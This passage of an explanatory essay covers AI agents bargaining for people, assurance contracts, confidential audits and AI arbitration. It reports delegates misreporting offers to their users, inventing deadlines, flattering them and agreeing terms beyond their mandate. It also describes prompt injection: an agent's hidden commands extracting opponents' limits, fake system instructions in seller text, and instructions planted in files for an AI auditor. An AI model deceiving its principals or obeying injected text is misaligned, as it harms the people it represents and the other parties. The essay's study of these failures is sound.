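| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | yes |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 7 points higher | not quite |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 higher | no |
| Fairness of a deal, where 4 is fair | 4.05 against 4.06 | no difference |

The median price was 12 dollars, so a couple of dollars per item is a lot. The same buyer paid 65 dollars for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and 38 when Haiku did. Similarly, *The Automated but Risky Game*, a 2025 simulation of consumer purchases, found that users with less capable agents face significant financial losses against stronger ones.

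People represented by the weaker agent do not seem to have noticed their disadvantage, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on prices. Anthropic showed people the results of all four versions and asked them to rank them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku, the weaker agent, in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus to rule out chance with any confidence, so a moderate preference for Opus could easily have gone undetected. In ordinary life people would see only one result, which makes a bad deal harder to recognise.

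The instructions people gave their agents mattered less than which model the agents used. Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, and their goods sold for about 6 dollars more, almost entirely because these employees had asked for higher prices in the interview. Their agents were not significantly more likely to sell things and paid no less for what they bought. When Anthropic reran the trading in Project Swap dozens of times, the model again mattered more than the instructions.

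A much larger contest suggests that good instructions can still matter a great deal. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited people to write instructions for a negotiating agent and drew 253 entrants from more than 50 countries. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so only the instructions differed. Each agent negotiated with every other over the price of a chair, a lease and a job offer, for about 120,000 negotiations in all.

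Agents with friendly instructions reached agreement more often, and they earned more points in the lease and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade one issue for another. When agents reached a deal, though, friendly ones got less out of it and assertive ones got more. The agent in the strongest entry overall was instructed to prepare before saying anything, by setting its priorities, price range and walk-away point and guessing the other side's. It reached agreement in 81 per cent of its negotiations and scored near the top for the total value of its deals and for its own share.

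The trials' results conflict less than they appear to. An employee who tells a capable model to negotiate hard adds little to what it already does, while a contestant has several rounds to refine a detailed plan for a small model that might not plan unprompted. For someone choosing a delegate, the model probably matters most, followed by whether it has a proper brief, and tone matters least.

### How delegates fail their principals

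The principal usually sees only what the delegate reports, and the report can be wrong. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, delegates misled or pressured their own users in 14.3 per cent of the games where a user was present. Some reported an offer of 52 dollars when the other side had offered 48. Others claimed to have sent a counteroffer when they hadn't, or invented a deadline to get the user to approve a deal. Delegates did this even when users sent only neutral stock phrases. A delegate trained to please can also flatter its principal by agreeing that an unrealistic price is reasonable, then blame the other side when talks fail.

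This kind of misconduct wasn't associated with better or worse payouts, so a principal who looks only at the results won't detect it. A simple protection is an approval screen that copies the standing offer from the negotiation record, instead of relying on the delegate's description, and shows the alternatives next to it.

An AI agent can also leak the limits of the person it negotiates for. In the contest, the entry that claimed the most value for itself hid commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions. Whenever an opponent then offered less than it had admitted it could, the agent asked how it was supposed to accept that. Opponents rated negotiating with it among the worst experiences in the contest, which lowered its overall ranking, but a person selling one car to a stranger may not care how the buyer rates the experience. The person who wrote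 the agent's instructions reported working for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations.

Withholding the true limit from the delegate protects against any such trick. A buyer who would pay 80 can authorize the delegate to spend up to 70 and require it to ask before going higher. A leak then reveals at most 70. The delegate will occasionally have to ask the buyer a question, and the deal may be lost if the buyer doesn't answer in time.

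Accepting the first offer is another common failure. In the Magentic Marketplace, agents chose the first proposal they received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying quickly gave sellers a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Their companion test on the order of search results used identical businesses, and if this test did too, taking the first proposal cost those customers nothing. In an ordinary market, where offers differ, it would cost them money. If three suppliers' quotes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 80 and 120, the first averages 100 and the lowest averages 90. Sellers would also learn to invest in fast replies instead of better prices. The delegate's software can enforce a minimum number of offers or a waiting period, which is more reliable than prompting the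 model to wait.

Sellers can also manipulate a buyer's AI agent through the text it reads. Some of the simulated restaurants' descriptions contained fake system instructions or false claims that health inspectors had closed rival restaurants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the manipulative restaurant.

Finally, a delegate may agree to something outside its mandate. Pan and colleagues saw one agent offer a lower hourly rate in return for guaranteed follow-on work, which it had no authority to negotiate. Misconduct towards the other side, such as offering unauthorized terms or inventing rival buyers, roughly doubled when a user was present. The delegate should therefore be able to sign only a form with fixed fields and limits, whatever it writes in the conversation.

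It is less clear who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. US states have long recognised contracts that automated systems make without human review, so Anthropic overstates slightly when it says that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf don't exist yet. But those laws were written for much simpler software, and courts have had little chance to decide what happens when an agent misreads its instructions.

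### Bargaining that was never worth the trouble

Companies already use automated negotiation where human negotiators would cost more than they could save. In 2022 Walmart began using software from Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff couldn't handle one by one. A *Harvard Business Review* article that year, written partly by Walmart managers, reported deals with roughly two thirds of the suppliers in an early pilot.

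Suppose a retailer's negotiator costs 500 per contract and typically saves 3 per cent. On a contract worth 10,000, the retailer spends 500 to save 300. If software gets the same saving for 5, the retailer comes out 295 ahead. But a lower price only moves money from supplier to retailer. Both gain only when they trade things they value differently, such as a small discount for payment a month earlier. Small suppliers facing a retailer's well-briefed agent are in much the same position as the employees with Haiku.

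An AI agent that negotiates many contracts can also repeat the same mistake in all of them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) proposes to measure these mistakes by comparing agents' results in supply-chain bargaining with the outcome game theory predicts for perfectly rational players. The comparison can distinguish an agent that creates value from one that gives it to the other side, or destroys it by stalling or accepting a deal worse than no deal.

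The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people could settle side effects such as noise and pollution among themselves if bargaining took no time, effort or money and the law made clear who had which rights. In practice, bargaining has always taken too much of these for this to work with more than a few neighbours. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argues that AI agents could make bargaining easy enough to use widely, within legal limits that no private deal could cross.

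Suppose a bakery's 4 a.m. deliveries deprive each of 200 residents of sleep worth 2 a day, and moving the deliveries would cost the baker 250 a day. The sleep is worth 400 a day to the residents together, so they could pay the baker to change and still come out ahead. Nobody would organise this today, because the time spent in meetings alone would be worth more than the sleep. AI delegates, one for each resident, could collect everyone's offers in a few minutes.

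But easy communication removes only one of the obstacles. A resident's contribution of 2 is unlikely to decide whether the deal goes through, so each resident does better by having their delegate report that they sleep soundly. If 80 of them do this, the other 120 can offer only 240 and the deal fails. Suppose instead that residents have a legal right to quiet, and the noise costs each of them only 1. The baker could pay everyone 1.20 and still profit. But if he needs all 200 to agree, one resident who holds out for 12 makes the deal unaffordable.

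Joseph Farrell made the general objection to Coase in 1987, arguing that private information can defeat voluntary bargaining even when talking takes no time or effort. The problem gets worse as more people have to agree to the same outcome, whereas a disappointed buyer in a market can go to another seller. Agents may therefore help Walmart's suppliers more than they help the bakery's neighbours, unless the neighbours can also commit to paying together.

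Another objection is that bargaining measures what people will pay, so a poor resident's sleep counts for less than a rich one's. Paying people to stop a nuisance may also encourage others to start one. A city trying Krier's idea would first have to decide who has the right to the early morning, because that determines who pays whom. The residents and the baker are unlikely to agree on this through their agents.

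## Getting people to commit when nobody wants to go first

The bakery's neighbours in the previous section could have outbid the baker, but each did better by claiming that the lorries didn't wake them. An assurance contract, a pledge that binds only if enough others also pledge, would solve part of their problem. If each resident promises 2 a day on condition that the promises add up to 250, nobody risks paying while the lorries keep coming at four in the morning. AI developers who offer to pause if their rivals do the same are making the same kind of promise.

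An assurance contract removes the fear of joining alone, but not the temptation to free ride. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) illustrates this with a town that must build a dike before the river floods. If the mayor promises that work will start only when enough people turn up, nobody risks wasting a day's work, but residents who expect the others to build the dike can still stay home.

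### Paying people when the drive fails

Suppose ten households each value a footbridge at 150, and it costs 1,000 to build. An organiser asks each household to pledge 110 and will build the bridge only if all ten do. If they all pledge, each gains 40. If any household refuses, nobody pays or gains anything.

Free riding is impossible here, because no household can have the bridge without pledging. But a household that expects another to refuse gains nothing by pledging, so it won't bother if pledging takes any effort. If every household expects this, nobody pledges. Tabarrok's solution, the dominant assurance contract, pays everyone who pledged if the drive fails. Here the organiser promises them 5 each.

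| | All nine others pledge | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Household pledges | 150 − 110 = 40 | 5 |
| Household refuses | 0 | 0 |

Each household is now better off pledging whatever the others do, which economists call a dominant choice. The organiser collects 1,100 and keeps 100 as a reward for taking the risk. If one household refuses, the organiser owes the other nine 45 in total. If everyone follows their own interest, the organiser never pays the bonus.

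The drive can fail because one household is away on holiday or values the bridge at only 100. A cautious organiser might therefore settle for nine pledges and raise the price to 112, since nine pledges of 110 would bring in only 990. A household that expects all nine others to pledge then gains 38 by pledging and 150 by refusing. One that expects exactly eight others to pledge still does better by pledging, because the bridge won't be built otherwise, so nine households pay and the tenth uses it for free.

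This still gets the bridge built if the households can settle which of them is the tenth. If they can't, and each pledges with the same probability, pledging and refusing are equally attractive when that probability is about 79 per cent. The drive then succeeds only about 36 per cent of the time. The organiser can avoid this by gating the bridge and giving keys only to households that pledged. Refusing then always yields nothing, so pledging is the best choice at any threshold (the number of participants at which the pledges take effect).

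The organiser also has to guess what people would pay. Tabarrok works through a case in which each person's value is private and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In a large group, the most profitable contract needs about half the people to pledge, and it succeeds only half the time. His formula implies that, after paying bonuses, an organiser would collect on average about 2 from a group of 100 for a good worth 50 to them, and about 20 from a group of 10,000 for a good worth 5,000. People pay only because their own pledge might decide the outcome, and in a large group it rarely does. For similar reasons, a LessWrong post, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, doubts that the contracts can raise much money unless the organiser can identify many people who value the good above some minimum.

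### Refund bonuses in the laboratory

*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) tested bonuses on 280 students in groups of ten. Each group had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project that would benefit all ten members, including any who gave nothing. The project was always worth more to the group than it cost.

| What contributors got back if the drive failed | Drives that succeeded | Average shortfall when they failed |
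|---|---|---|
| Their money | 43.5% | 86 |
| Their money plus 20% | 60.5% | 29 |
| Their money, plus 20% on anything pledged in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 |

Both bonuses clearly helped. The difference between them could be chance, but paying only for early pledges costs the organiser less. Without a bonus, a drive that started slowly usually failed, because students who saw others holding back were less likely to give in the second minute. When all pledges earned the bonus, many students waited until the last seconds, and some drives narrowly missed the target. The early bonus brought in 234 of the 300 dollars halfway through, compared with about 165 in the other two versions.

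These projects were worth twice their cost on average. A real organiser doesn't know a project's value in advance, and has to pay the bonuses if it proves unpopular. Because of that risk, offering a bonus can signal that a project is good. In *Signaling Quality* (2024), the same three researchers let fundraisers who knew whether their project was good or bad decide whether to offer a bonus. The fundraisers offered bonuses more than twice as often for good projects as for bad ones, and investors backed projects with a bonus at more than three times the rate of those without.

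### Pledging a name

An organiser can return money when a drive fails, but can't make a name secret again once it has been revealed. This matters when employees want to criticise their employer, or academics want to defend an unpopular view, but each will sign a letter only if others do too.

*Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (Cashman, 2026) gives an example in which one person has signed a public letter and four others would like to. Counting their own name, the first of the four needs at least two names on the letter, the second needs three, and the last two need five each. The letter stops at three names, because a fourth signer would be one of only four. If somebody collects the last two signatures in private and publishes them together, the letter reaches five names, which is enough for everyone on it. Another person who needs six names can then sign openly.

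Cashman's *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) analyses when people would sign such a contract. An administrator holds the signatures, publishes them all if their number reaches the threshold, and otherwise destroys them. In his model, some people, the vanguard, will sign whatever happens. The rest value speaking out but fear retaliation, which hurts each signer less the longer the published list is. Nobody knows exactly how favourable conditions are, but each person has a rough idea. People who sign an open letter always get the satisfaction of speaking out and face retaliation, while those who sign the contract do so only if the list reaches the threshold. Signing the contract also takes a little trouble, whether or not the list is published.

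If people's estimates of the conditions are nearly accurate, the model predicts a sharp cutoff, with people signing when conditions look better than the cutoff and staying silent when they look worse. In Cashman's example, conditions range from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), speaking out is worth 0.4, and the threshold is 60 per cent of the population. Retaliation lowers a person's payoff by 1 minus the share of the population on the list, and signing the contract lowers it by 0.02. The cutoff is 0.618 for the contract and 0.643 for open signing, so the contract gets people to speak in somewhat worse conditions.

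Suppose conditions are at 0.63, between the two cutoffs. The vanguard is then 47.8 per cent of the population, and another 22.6 per cent might join. In the model, each of these potential joiners, when near the cutoff, treats every possible turnout among the rest of this group as equally likely. An open list would then include 59.1 per cent of the population on average, so the harm from retaliation would be 0.409. This is slightly more than speaking out is worth, so they stay silent. Suppose instead that the administrator publishes only lists of at least 60 per cent. These average 65.2 per cent, which reduces the harm from retaliation to 0.348 and leaves a gain of 0.052. On the same assumption about turnout, the list has a 46 per cent chance of getting this long, so signing is worth 0.024, just above the 0.02 they lose by signing. They all sign, and 70.4 per cent of the population speak out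 instead of 47.8.

The contract's advantage is narrow, since it changes behaviour over only about 2.5 per cent of the range. If signing cost 0.03 instead of 0.02, the contract's cutoff would rise to 0.647 and the open letter would do better. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real group, but they suggest an organiser should make signing very easy.

The contract also has several other requirements. A larger group has to be safer, because if an employer can punish two hundred people as easily as two, the contract adds a burden without reducing the danger. The threshold has to be high enough to protect the people it brings in, but still within reach. The vanguard has to be able to reach the threshold alone when conditions are very good, or the model still allows an outcome in which everyone else stays silent. If it can already do so in present conditions, the contract is unnecessary.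 Failed lists have to stay secret, because publishing them would expose the signers just as an open letter does, after a more laborious signing process.

A false organiser may be collecting names for the employer. A person who signs such a contract faces retaliation alongside only the vanguard and gets nothing in return. At conditions of 0.63, the harm is about 0.52 and the expected gain from an honest contract is only 0.004. By Cashman's formula, people would have to be more than 99 per cent sure the organiser is honest before signing. At 0.7, where signing is more clearly worthwhile, they would still need to be about 94 per cent sure. The need for so much trust may be the biggest obstacle to using these contracts, since the people who most need one have the most to lose from a leak.

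An opponent of the letter might also sign it to push the list over the threshold, then publicly withdraw and leave the rest with less protection than they were promised. If 200 names are enough for safety and up to 20 signers might withdraw, the threshold should be 220. If the organiser is sure of 50 signers and thinks up to a tenth of the others might withdraw, the threshold should be 217. The extra names are unnecessary if the employer would go after everyone on the original list anyway, because those who withdraw still take up some of its attention.

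This is all theory, and Cashman has only proposed experiments to test it. He cites an existing experiment by Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht (2026) that supports two of the premises. Students voted on whether transgender women should compete in women's college sports. Attaching names to the votes discouraged students from expressing controversial views, and their willingness to be named depended on how many others agreed with them. The experiment did not test a contract that publishes a whole group's names together.

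### The tools and their record

Several services already use conditional pledges, though what people pledge varies a good deal.

| Service | What people pledge | When the pledge takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | Money for a product or creative project | The campaign reaches its target by the deadline |
| Callisto | A confidential record of a sexual assault | Another user names the same attacker |
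| Spartacus.app | To take part in an action under their own name | The campaign reaches its threshold |
| Open Code Pledge | To publish the code behind their research | Enough researchers have made the same promise |
| Wait Until 8th | Not to give their child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade | Ten families in the same school year have signed |

Kickstarter, which has run since 2009, is by far the most successful. Roughly four in ten of its campaigns reach their target. Most backers are buying something they would not get otherwise, like the households with keys to the bridge, so free riding is less of a problem than it would be for a public park. But the contract covers only the fundraising. Ethan Mollick surveyed tens of thousands of backers and estimated in 2015 that about 9 per cent of funded projects never delivered the promised rewards.

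Callisto, a nonprofit that serves students at American universities, needs only two people for a match. It then puts them in touch with a counsellor who explains their options, and they decide what to do next. The threshold can be this low because a second account makes the first more credible, even if two people are no safer from retaliation than one. In its early years, Callisto reported that about 15 per cent of the people who used its matching system found a match. We can't tell from that figure how many of them would have come forward anyway.

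Wait Until 8th has attracted tens of thousands of families. Its pledge is close to a stag hunt, because many parents would wait if their child were not the only one without a phone. Ten families is enough to give a child some company. The Open Code Pledge has the practical advantage that anybody can see whether a researcher's code is online. I wouldn't treat the number of signatures on either pledge as evidence of changed behaviour, since some signers would have waited or published their code anyway.

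Spartacus.app comes closest to Cashman's contract. According to its funding appeal on Manifund, *an online platform to solve collective action and coordination problems*, founder Jordan Braunstein and a collaborator received $34,000 in February 2024 and launched a first version that June. A campaign's organiser sets a threshold and can restrict who joins, for example with invitation codes. Everyone can see how many people have committed, but the software reveals their names only if the campaign succeeds. The appeal's example is a software engineer who worries about dangerous features in his company's next AI release and wants to find colleagues who agree. The platform can't force anyone to follow through, according to the appeal.

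The project has struggled since then. In a spring 2026 update on Manifund, Braunstein wrote that small pilots had rarely reached their thresholds or had any measurable effect. Trade unions and nonprofits were slow to approve an unproven tool, and for most of 2025 he kept hearing that no organisation wanted to be the first to use it. One engineer left in early 2025, and a second disappeared in January 2026. Braunstein had eight to ten weeks of money left and was turning to groups concerned with AI safety. Nine organisations, some outside that field, had offered to run pilots if he found funding.

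He also found that the most valuable uses were hard to plan for, because they depended on short periods when a group was ready to act, which only its members could recognize. This seems a plausible general explanation for why such platforms struggle. Before Groupon sold discount coupons, its founders had raised millions for The Point, a general platform for collective action that never found a way to make money.

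### Commitments enforced by software

On most of these services, people have to trust whoever runs the site. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, can reduce this need when the pledge is money. The ten households could send 110 each to the program, and the organiser could deposit 45 to cover the bonuses. If all ten payments arrive by the deadline, the program pays the organiser. Otherwise it refunds each household that paid, with 5 extra. The organiser can't take the pledges before the deadline or refuse to pay the bonuses, and everyone can read the rules beforehand.

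The program can't check whether the organiser then builds the bridge, because it can read only what somebody records on the blockchain. Pledges to do something are also hard to check. Gitcoin's *Credible Commitment Mechanism*, a grant proposal, would have members stake money on taking an action by a certain date, provided enough others staked too. Anyone who failed to act would lose their stake to those who had acted, and an early version would use GPS to check. But GPS can at best show that a phone was at a protest or a beach clean-up, and its owner can fake the location or lend the phone to a friend. Members may also have little reason to remind each other, because if ten people stake 100 each and three fail to turn up, the other seven gain about 43 each.

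Mistakes in the code can be expensive, since a program may make a wrong payment before anyone can stop it. Cashman cites a 2025 review of the flaws behind about a billion dollars of losses in such programs. He also points out that a blockchain is a poor place to keep secret signatures. Even if the software encrypts them, observers can see when each one arrives and may be able to link it to a person. The encrypted record is also permanent, so somebody who obtains the key years later can read the names from a campaign that failed.

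### What the organiser has to decide

The threshold is the hardest choice, because it has to be a number at which people would feel safe, and the organiser can't ask them openly. A threshold that is too low exposes a group too small to protect itself, while one that is too high is never reached. A reasonable approach is to estimate the smallest safe number from private conversations, add a margin for people who might back out, and let others sign openly after publication. The organiser should not raise the threshold after people have signed, even if the campaign is doing well.

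A deadline that comes too early stops a campaign that would have succeeded. If it comes too late, some signers will have left the company or changed their minds, and the list will have had more time to leak. A campaign with no deadline never officially fails, so the organiser never destroys the list. The laboratory results suggest rewarding early pledges, because otherwise people wait to see what others do and the outcome depends on a last-minute rush.

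Whether to show the running count depends on what people are risking. Cason and colleagues quote Benjamin Franklin's advice to fundraisers to start with people who are sure to give, then show the list to those who are undecided. That works for donations, though a count that stays low will put people off. With a sensitive letter, an employer who sees even a bare number learns that a campaign exists and how close it is to success. If the count rises just after someone is seen talking to the organiser, the employer may also guess that this person signed. Cashman therefore distinguishes hiding the names on a failed list from hiding the attempt itself. His model assumes that the organiser does both, which limits recruitment to private invitations.

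Proof of eligibility stops a manager from using fake signatures to expose real signers. Suppose names are published once 200 people sign, and one real employee has signed. A manager who can add 199 invented signatures triggers publication and learns the employee's name. A Kickstarter creator who is 100 short of the goal can do something similar but less harmful, by adding the money from a friend's account and collecting everyone else's. However, using the company's login system to verify employees could show the company who is interested. Cashman suggests that a registrar should give every eligible person a digital credential before any campaign exists, so that having one doesn't show interest in any campaign. The software can then reject a second signature from the same credential without learning whose it is.

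Finally, somebody has to hold the names. Giving them to a law firm or trade union is simple, but one dishonest employee or one court order could expose everybody. Another option is to encrypt the signatures and split the key among several trustees. *SeCritMass* (Breuer, 2024) presents a petition of this kind, in which the signatures become readable only once enough people have signed. If any three of five trustees can open the list together, the system tolerates two corrupt or two absent trustees, but three corrupt ones can leak the list and three absent ones can leave a successful petition locked. The trustees also have to erase their parts of the key when a campaign fails, and signers can't check that they have. It therefore helps to choose trustees who are unlikely to cooperate in a leak, such as a union, a professional body and a law firm with no ties to the employer.

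## Checking that promises are kept and settling disputes

A conditional pledge gets people to promise together, but somebody still has to check that they do what they promised. The proof is often in files that the promiser has good reason to keep secret. Suppose a cocoa trader promises a chocolate maker that none of its beans come from farms that cleared forest after 2020. The obvious proof is a list of the farms, but the chocolate maker could use that list to buy from them directly. If the trader refuses to share it, the chocolate maker has to trust the promise without proof or buy from someone else.

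### Four ways to check a secret

The trader doesn't have to hand its files to the chocolate maker. A human inspector or an AI auditor can read them and report only a conclusion. The two firms can also run an agreed program in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't look into. Or the trader can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else. The table starts with the method that requires the most trust in people.

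| Method | What it establishes | What the parties must still trust | Cost and state in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human inspector | A professional's opinion on the agreed questions | The inspector's honesty, skill and silence | Days of skilled work per audit; routine |
| AI auditor that both sides hire | A model's opinion after reading every file | The model's judgement, and its operator's promise to delete the files | Cheap to run, expensive to test; prototypes |
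| Program in a secure enclave | An agreed program produced the result, and nobody saw the data | The chip maker, the program, and anyone who can touch the machine | Rented cloud machines plus specialist engineering; first pilots with real secrets |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A stated calculation on fixed data gave the stated result | The mathematics and the software that implements it | Far more computing than the calculation itself; routine on blockchains, impractical for large AI models |

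An AI auditor can read every invoice, where a human would read a sample. But the trader being audited controls the files and could hide instructions to the auditor in them. The parties can test an auditor beforehand on invented companies, some of which cheat, and count its mistakes.

Attestation is a signed statement that lets outsiders check which program an enclave is running. Both sides first read the audit program and agree on it. When the enclave loads the program, the chip computes a fingerprint, a short number that changes if a single character of the code changes, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. Each side checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed program, and only then sends its data, encrypted so that only this enclave can read them. The program releases only the agreed answer. When the enclave shuts down, the chip discards the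 key to the enclave's memory, so neither side has to rely on a promise to delete the data.

The protection is weakest against someone with physical access to the machine. TEE.fail, an attack published by academic researchers in October 2025, used less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD chips and forge attestations. The trader and the chocolate maker should therefore put the machine somewhere that neither of them controls.

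The classic illustration of a zero-knowledge proof uses a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind friend. You want to convince the friend that the balls differ without revealing which is red. The friend hides the balls, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks you whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and your chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. Modern proofs use arithmetic instead of balls and need no exchange of questions and answers. The trader could publish a fingerprint of its purchase records and then prove that every entry names a farm on a certified list, without showing which farms.

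Proving that an AI model ran correctly takes much longer. The 2024 system zkLLM needed just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. At that speed, proving the work of an auditor that ran once for each of 10,000 documents would take over 100 days. Proof systems are faster now, but an enclave is the more realistic choice for anything that involves a language model.

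### One audit, from questions to report

Forethought's sketch of confidential monitoring starts with a contract in which the trader and the chocolate maker jointly hire an AI auditor and specify the questions it will answer. They might ask whether any cocoa delivered this year came from a farm that cleared forest after 2020. They should also limit the possible answers to a set list, such as yes, no and cannot tell, because a free-form answer could reveal the farms.

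The auditor then reads the trader's records, asks for anything that seems to be missing, and tracks how strongly each finding supports each explanation. Suppose it starts with a 10 per cent suspicion of cheating, or odds of 1 to 9. The trader delivered 1,200 tonnes but bought only 1,000 from certified farms. If a gap like this is six times as likely when a trader cheats, the odds rise to 6 to 9, or 40 per cent. The auditor asks for the warehouse records, which show 200 tonnes left over from the year before. If an honest trader could always produce such a record but only one cheat in ten could, the suspicion falls to about 6 per cent.

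The first part of the report answers the agreed questions, and the second states how confident the auditor is that it saw everything and that nobody tried to distort its conclusions. The second part matters as much as the first, because "no violation found" means little if half the invoices were missing. Both firms receive the report, and the operator deletes the trader's data.

### Whether the data are complete and real

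The warehouse record came from the trader itself. If half of all cheats would forge one, an honest trader is only twice as likely as a cheat to produce it, and the suspicion should stay at 25 per cent. Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs do not help, because they guarantee that a calculation was done correctly, not that its inputs are true. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after 1.9 billion euros supposedly in its accounts turned out not to exist. Its auditors had relied for years on false confirmations of the balances.

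To find invented entries, accountants pick items from the books and check that they are real. If 5 per cent of the trader's recorded purchases are fake and an inspector visits the farms behind 50 purchases chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one fake is 92 per cent. If only 1 per cent are fake, it is 39 per cent. Sampling the books can't reveal a delivery that the trader never wrote down, so to find missing entries accountants start from outside evidence, for instance by noting lorries at the port and checking that each appears in the books.

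The trader can also commit to its records early by publishing a fingerprint of its books every night. It then can't rewrite them after learning what the auditor will ask. It can still record lies, but it has to invent them before knowing which ones it will need. Records held by banks, hauliers and customs offices are harder to fake, because the trader would need accomplices.

The most useful kinds of confidential monitoring must be very reliable. Forethought suggests building prototypes that try to detect whether their surroundings are fake, and perhaps one day sending robot inspectors to interview employees. It guesses that early uses could include financial audits for investors, supply chain checks, and checks that a company in a lawsuit withheld only legally privileged documents.

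### What the pilots have achieved

A tester who sends an AI developer the test questions risks the developer training on them, and a developer who hands over the model risks its theft. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025), outside scrutiny has depended on secure physical rooms or tight limits on the questions. The paper presents software from the nonprofit OpenMined as a way to make such scrutiny routine.

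OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that in 2024 Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute rehearsed double-blind evaluation using only public material, the old model GPT-2 and part of a biology dataset. *Attestable Audits* (2025) built a prototype around Llama-3.1, a model anyone can download. Its enclave loads the model, the audit code and the test data, runs the tests, and publishes a signed result in a public registry. There, users can check that the model they are talking to is the one that passed.

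The first test with real secrets on both sides took place in August 2026. Google DeepMind put a Gemini Flash Lite model into an enclave, and outside evaluators supplied confidential questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, ran the first evaluation, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second. The evaluators never saw the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and Google DeepMind never saw the prompts or responses. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm (*Double Blind Evals*, 2026).

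The main result is that the arrangement worked with several organisations' lawyers, security staff and real assets involved. The test was modest because Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a lightweight model that ran on a single graphics processor, whereas the largest models need many. The machine also belonged to Google's cloud service, so the evaluators relied on the chips to keep out the company that owned both the model and the building. That may be acceptable for safety benchmarks, but a government with classified test questions would probably want a neutral site.

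An answer can also reveal private information even when the data stay sealed. Someone who learns the average salary in a team of five, and then the average after one person leaves, can work out what that person earned. The UK Government Digital Service's *using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes a pilot in which an enclave adds up statistics from two sites, hides any result below 5 and adds random noise to the rest. If one person can change a count by at most 1, noise at the pilot's setting changes the count by less than 3 about 95 per cent of the time. An error of that size matters little for a count of 2,000 but makes a count of 6 unreliable.

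Adding noise to protect private data doesn't work on a written report. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) tests an enclave in which one language model works on private data and another, from a different vendor, monitors and rewords the output. Rewording should also break up any message hidden in the exact choice of words. The system can't yet pick out the sensitive details in its input as it runs, so somebody has to identify them.

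### When the institution would rather not be checked

The trader agreed to the audit because it wanted the sale. A ministry or police force may have no such reason, and the public can't switch to another one. Forethought therefore treats structured transparency for democratic oversight separately from monitoring between willing parties. In the ambitious version of this oversight, the law would require an institution to routinely deposit its operational records in a sealed environment that an oversight body controls. AI systems would compare the records with press releases, budgets and official filings, investigate mismatches, and pass only the serious ones to a person.

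Forethought's example is the British Post Office, which prosecuted hundreds of branch managers over false losses reported by its faulty Horizon computer system. The Post Office insisted that Horizon was reliable while technical staff were logging its errors. A checking system should find this kind of mismatch, but the error log belonged to Fujitsu, the contractor that ran Horizon, so a law that covered only the Post Office's own files might not have applied to it.

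An unwilling institution may also tamper with what it deposits, or move sensitive discussions to phone calls. A false accusation can ruin a department's reputation, so Forethought proposes a right of rebuttal that would let the institution submit further data to the system. Forethought suggests starting with uses that require no new powers. Developers could test the tools on public files from old scandals, such as Enron's emails, or compare agencies' claims with published statistics. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US government agencies, already have legal access to withheld documents and could use AI to check whether the stated reasons for secrecy are valid.

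### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an AI auditor checks 1,000 honest firms and 10 that cheat, and it wrongly flags 2 per cent of the honest ones. Even if it catches all 10 cheats, it also flags about 20 honest firms, so a flagged firm is about twice as likely to be honest as to be cheating.

A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of those made by the first. Suppose each check catches 90 per cent of cheats and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest firms, and the first leaves 9 cheats and 20 honest firms under suspicion. After the second, about 8 cheats and 0.4 honest firms remain, so about 95 per cent of the accused are guilty. If the second check uses the same model and repeats half of the first's false alarms, 10 honest firms remain under suspicion. The second check should therefore come from a person or a very different system.

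False alarms also weaken the deterrent. In the first section's example, a party that broke its promise had a one-in-two chance of losing 3, which was enough to outweigh the 1 it gained by cheating a partner who joined. If one honest party in five is also penalised by mistake, an honest party loses 0.6 on average and a cheating party loses 1.5. The difference of 0.9 is less than the 1 gained by cheating, so cheating is again the better choice. Checks that lead to penalties therefore need a fair way for parties to contest them.

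### The steps of an AI arbitration

Arbitration is a private alternative to court, in which the parties agree in advance to accept a neutral person's decision. It costs too much for many small deals. Suppose a café owner would pay 400 for a website worth 500 to her, but one designer in five takes the money and never delivers. If arbitration costs more than she could recover, she won't use it, and the deal is worth nothing to her on average. If a ruling costs her 20 and gets the money back, the deal is worth 76 on average.

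Forethought sketches how an AI arbitrator could provide such a ruling:

1. *Reading the contract.* When the parties sign, the system extracts the main terms, and both sides confirm its interpretation. It can point out that "a working booking page" is vague while they are still on good terms.
2. *Gathering evidence.* If they fall out, it collects messages and transaction records from connected platforms and interviews each side.
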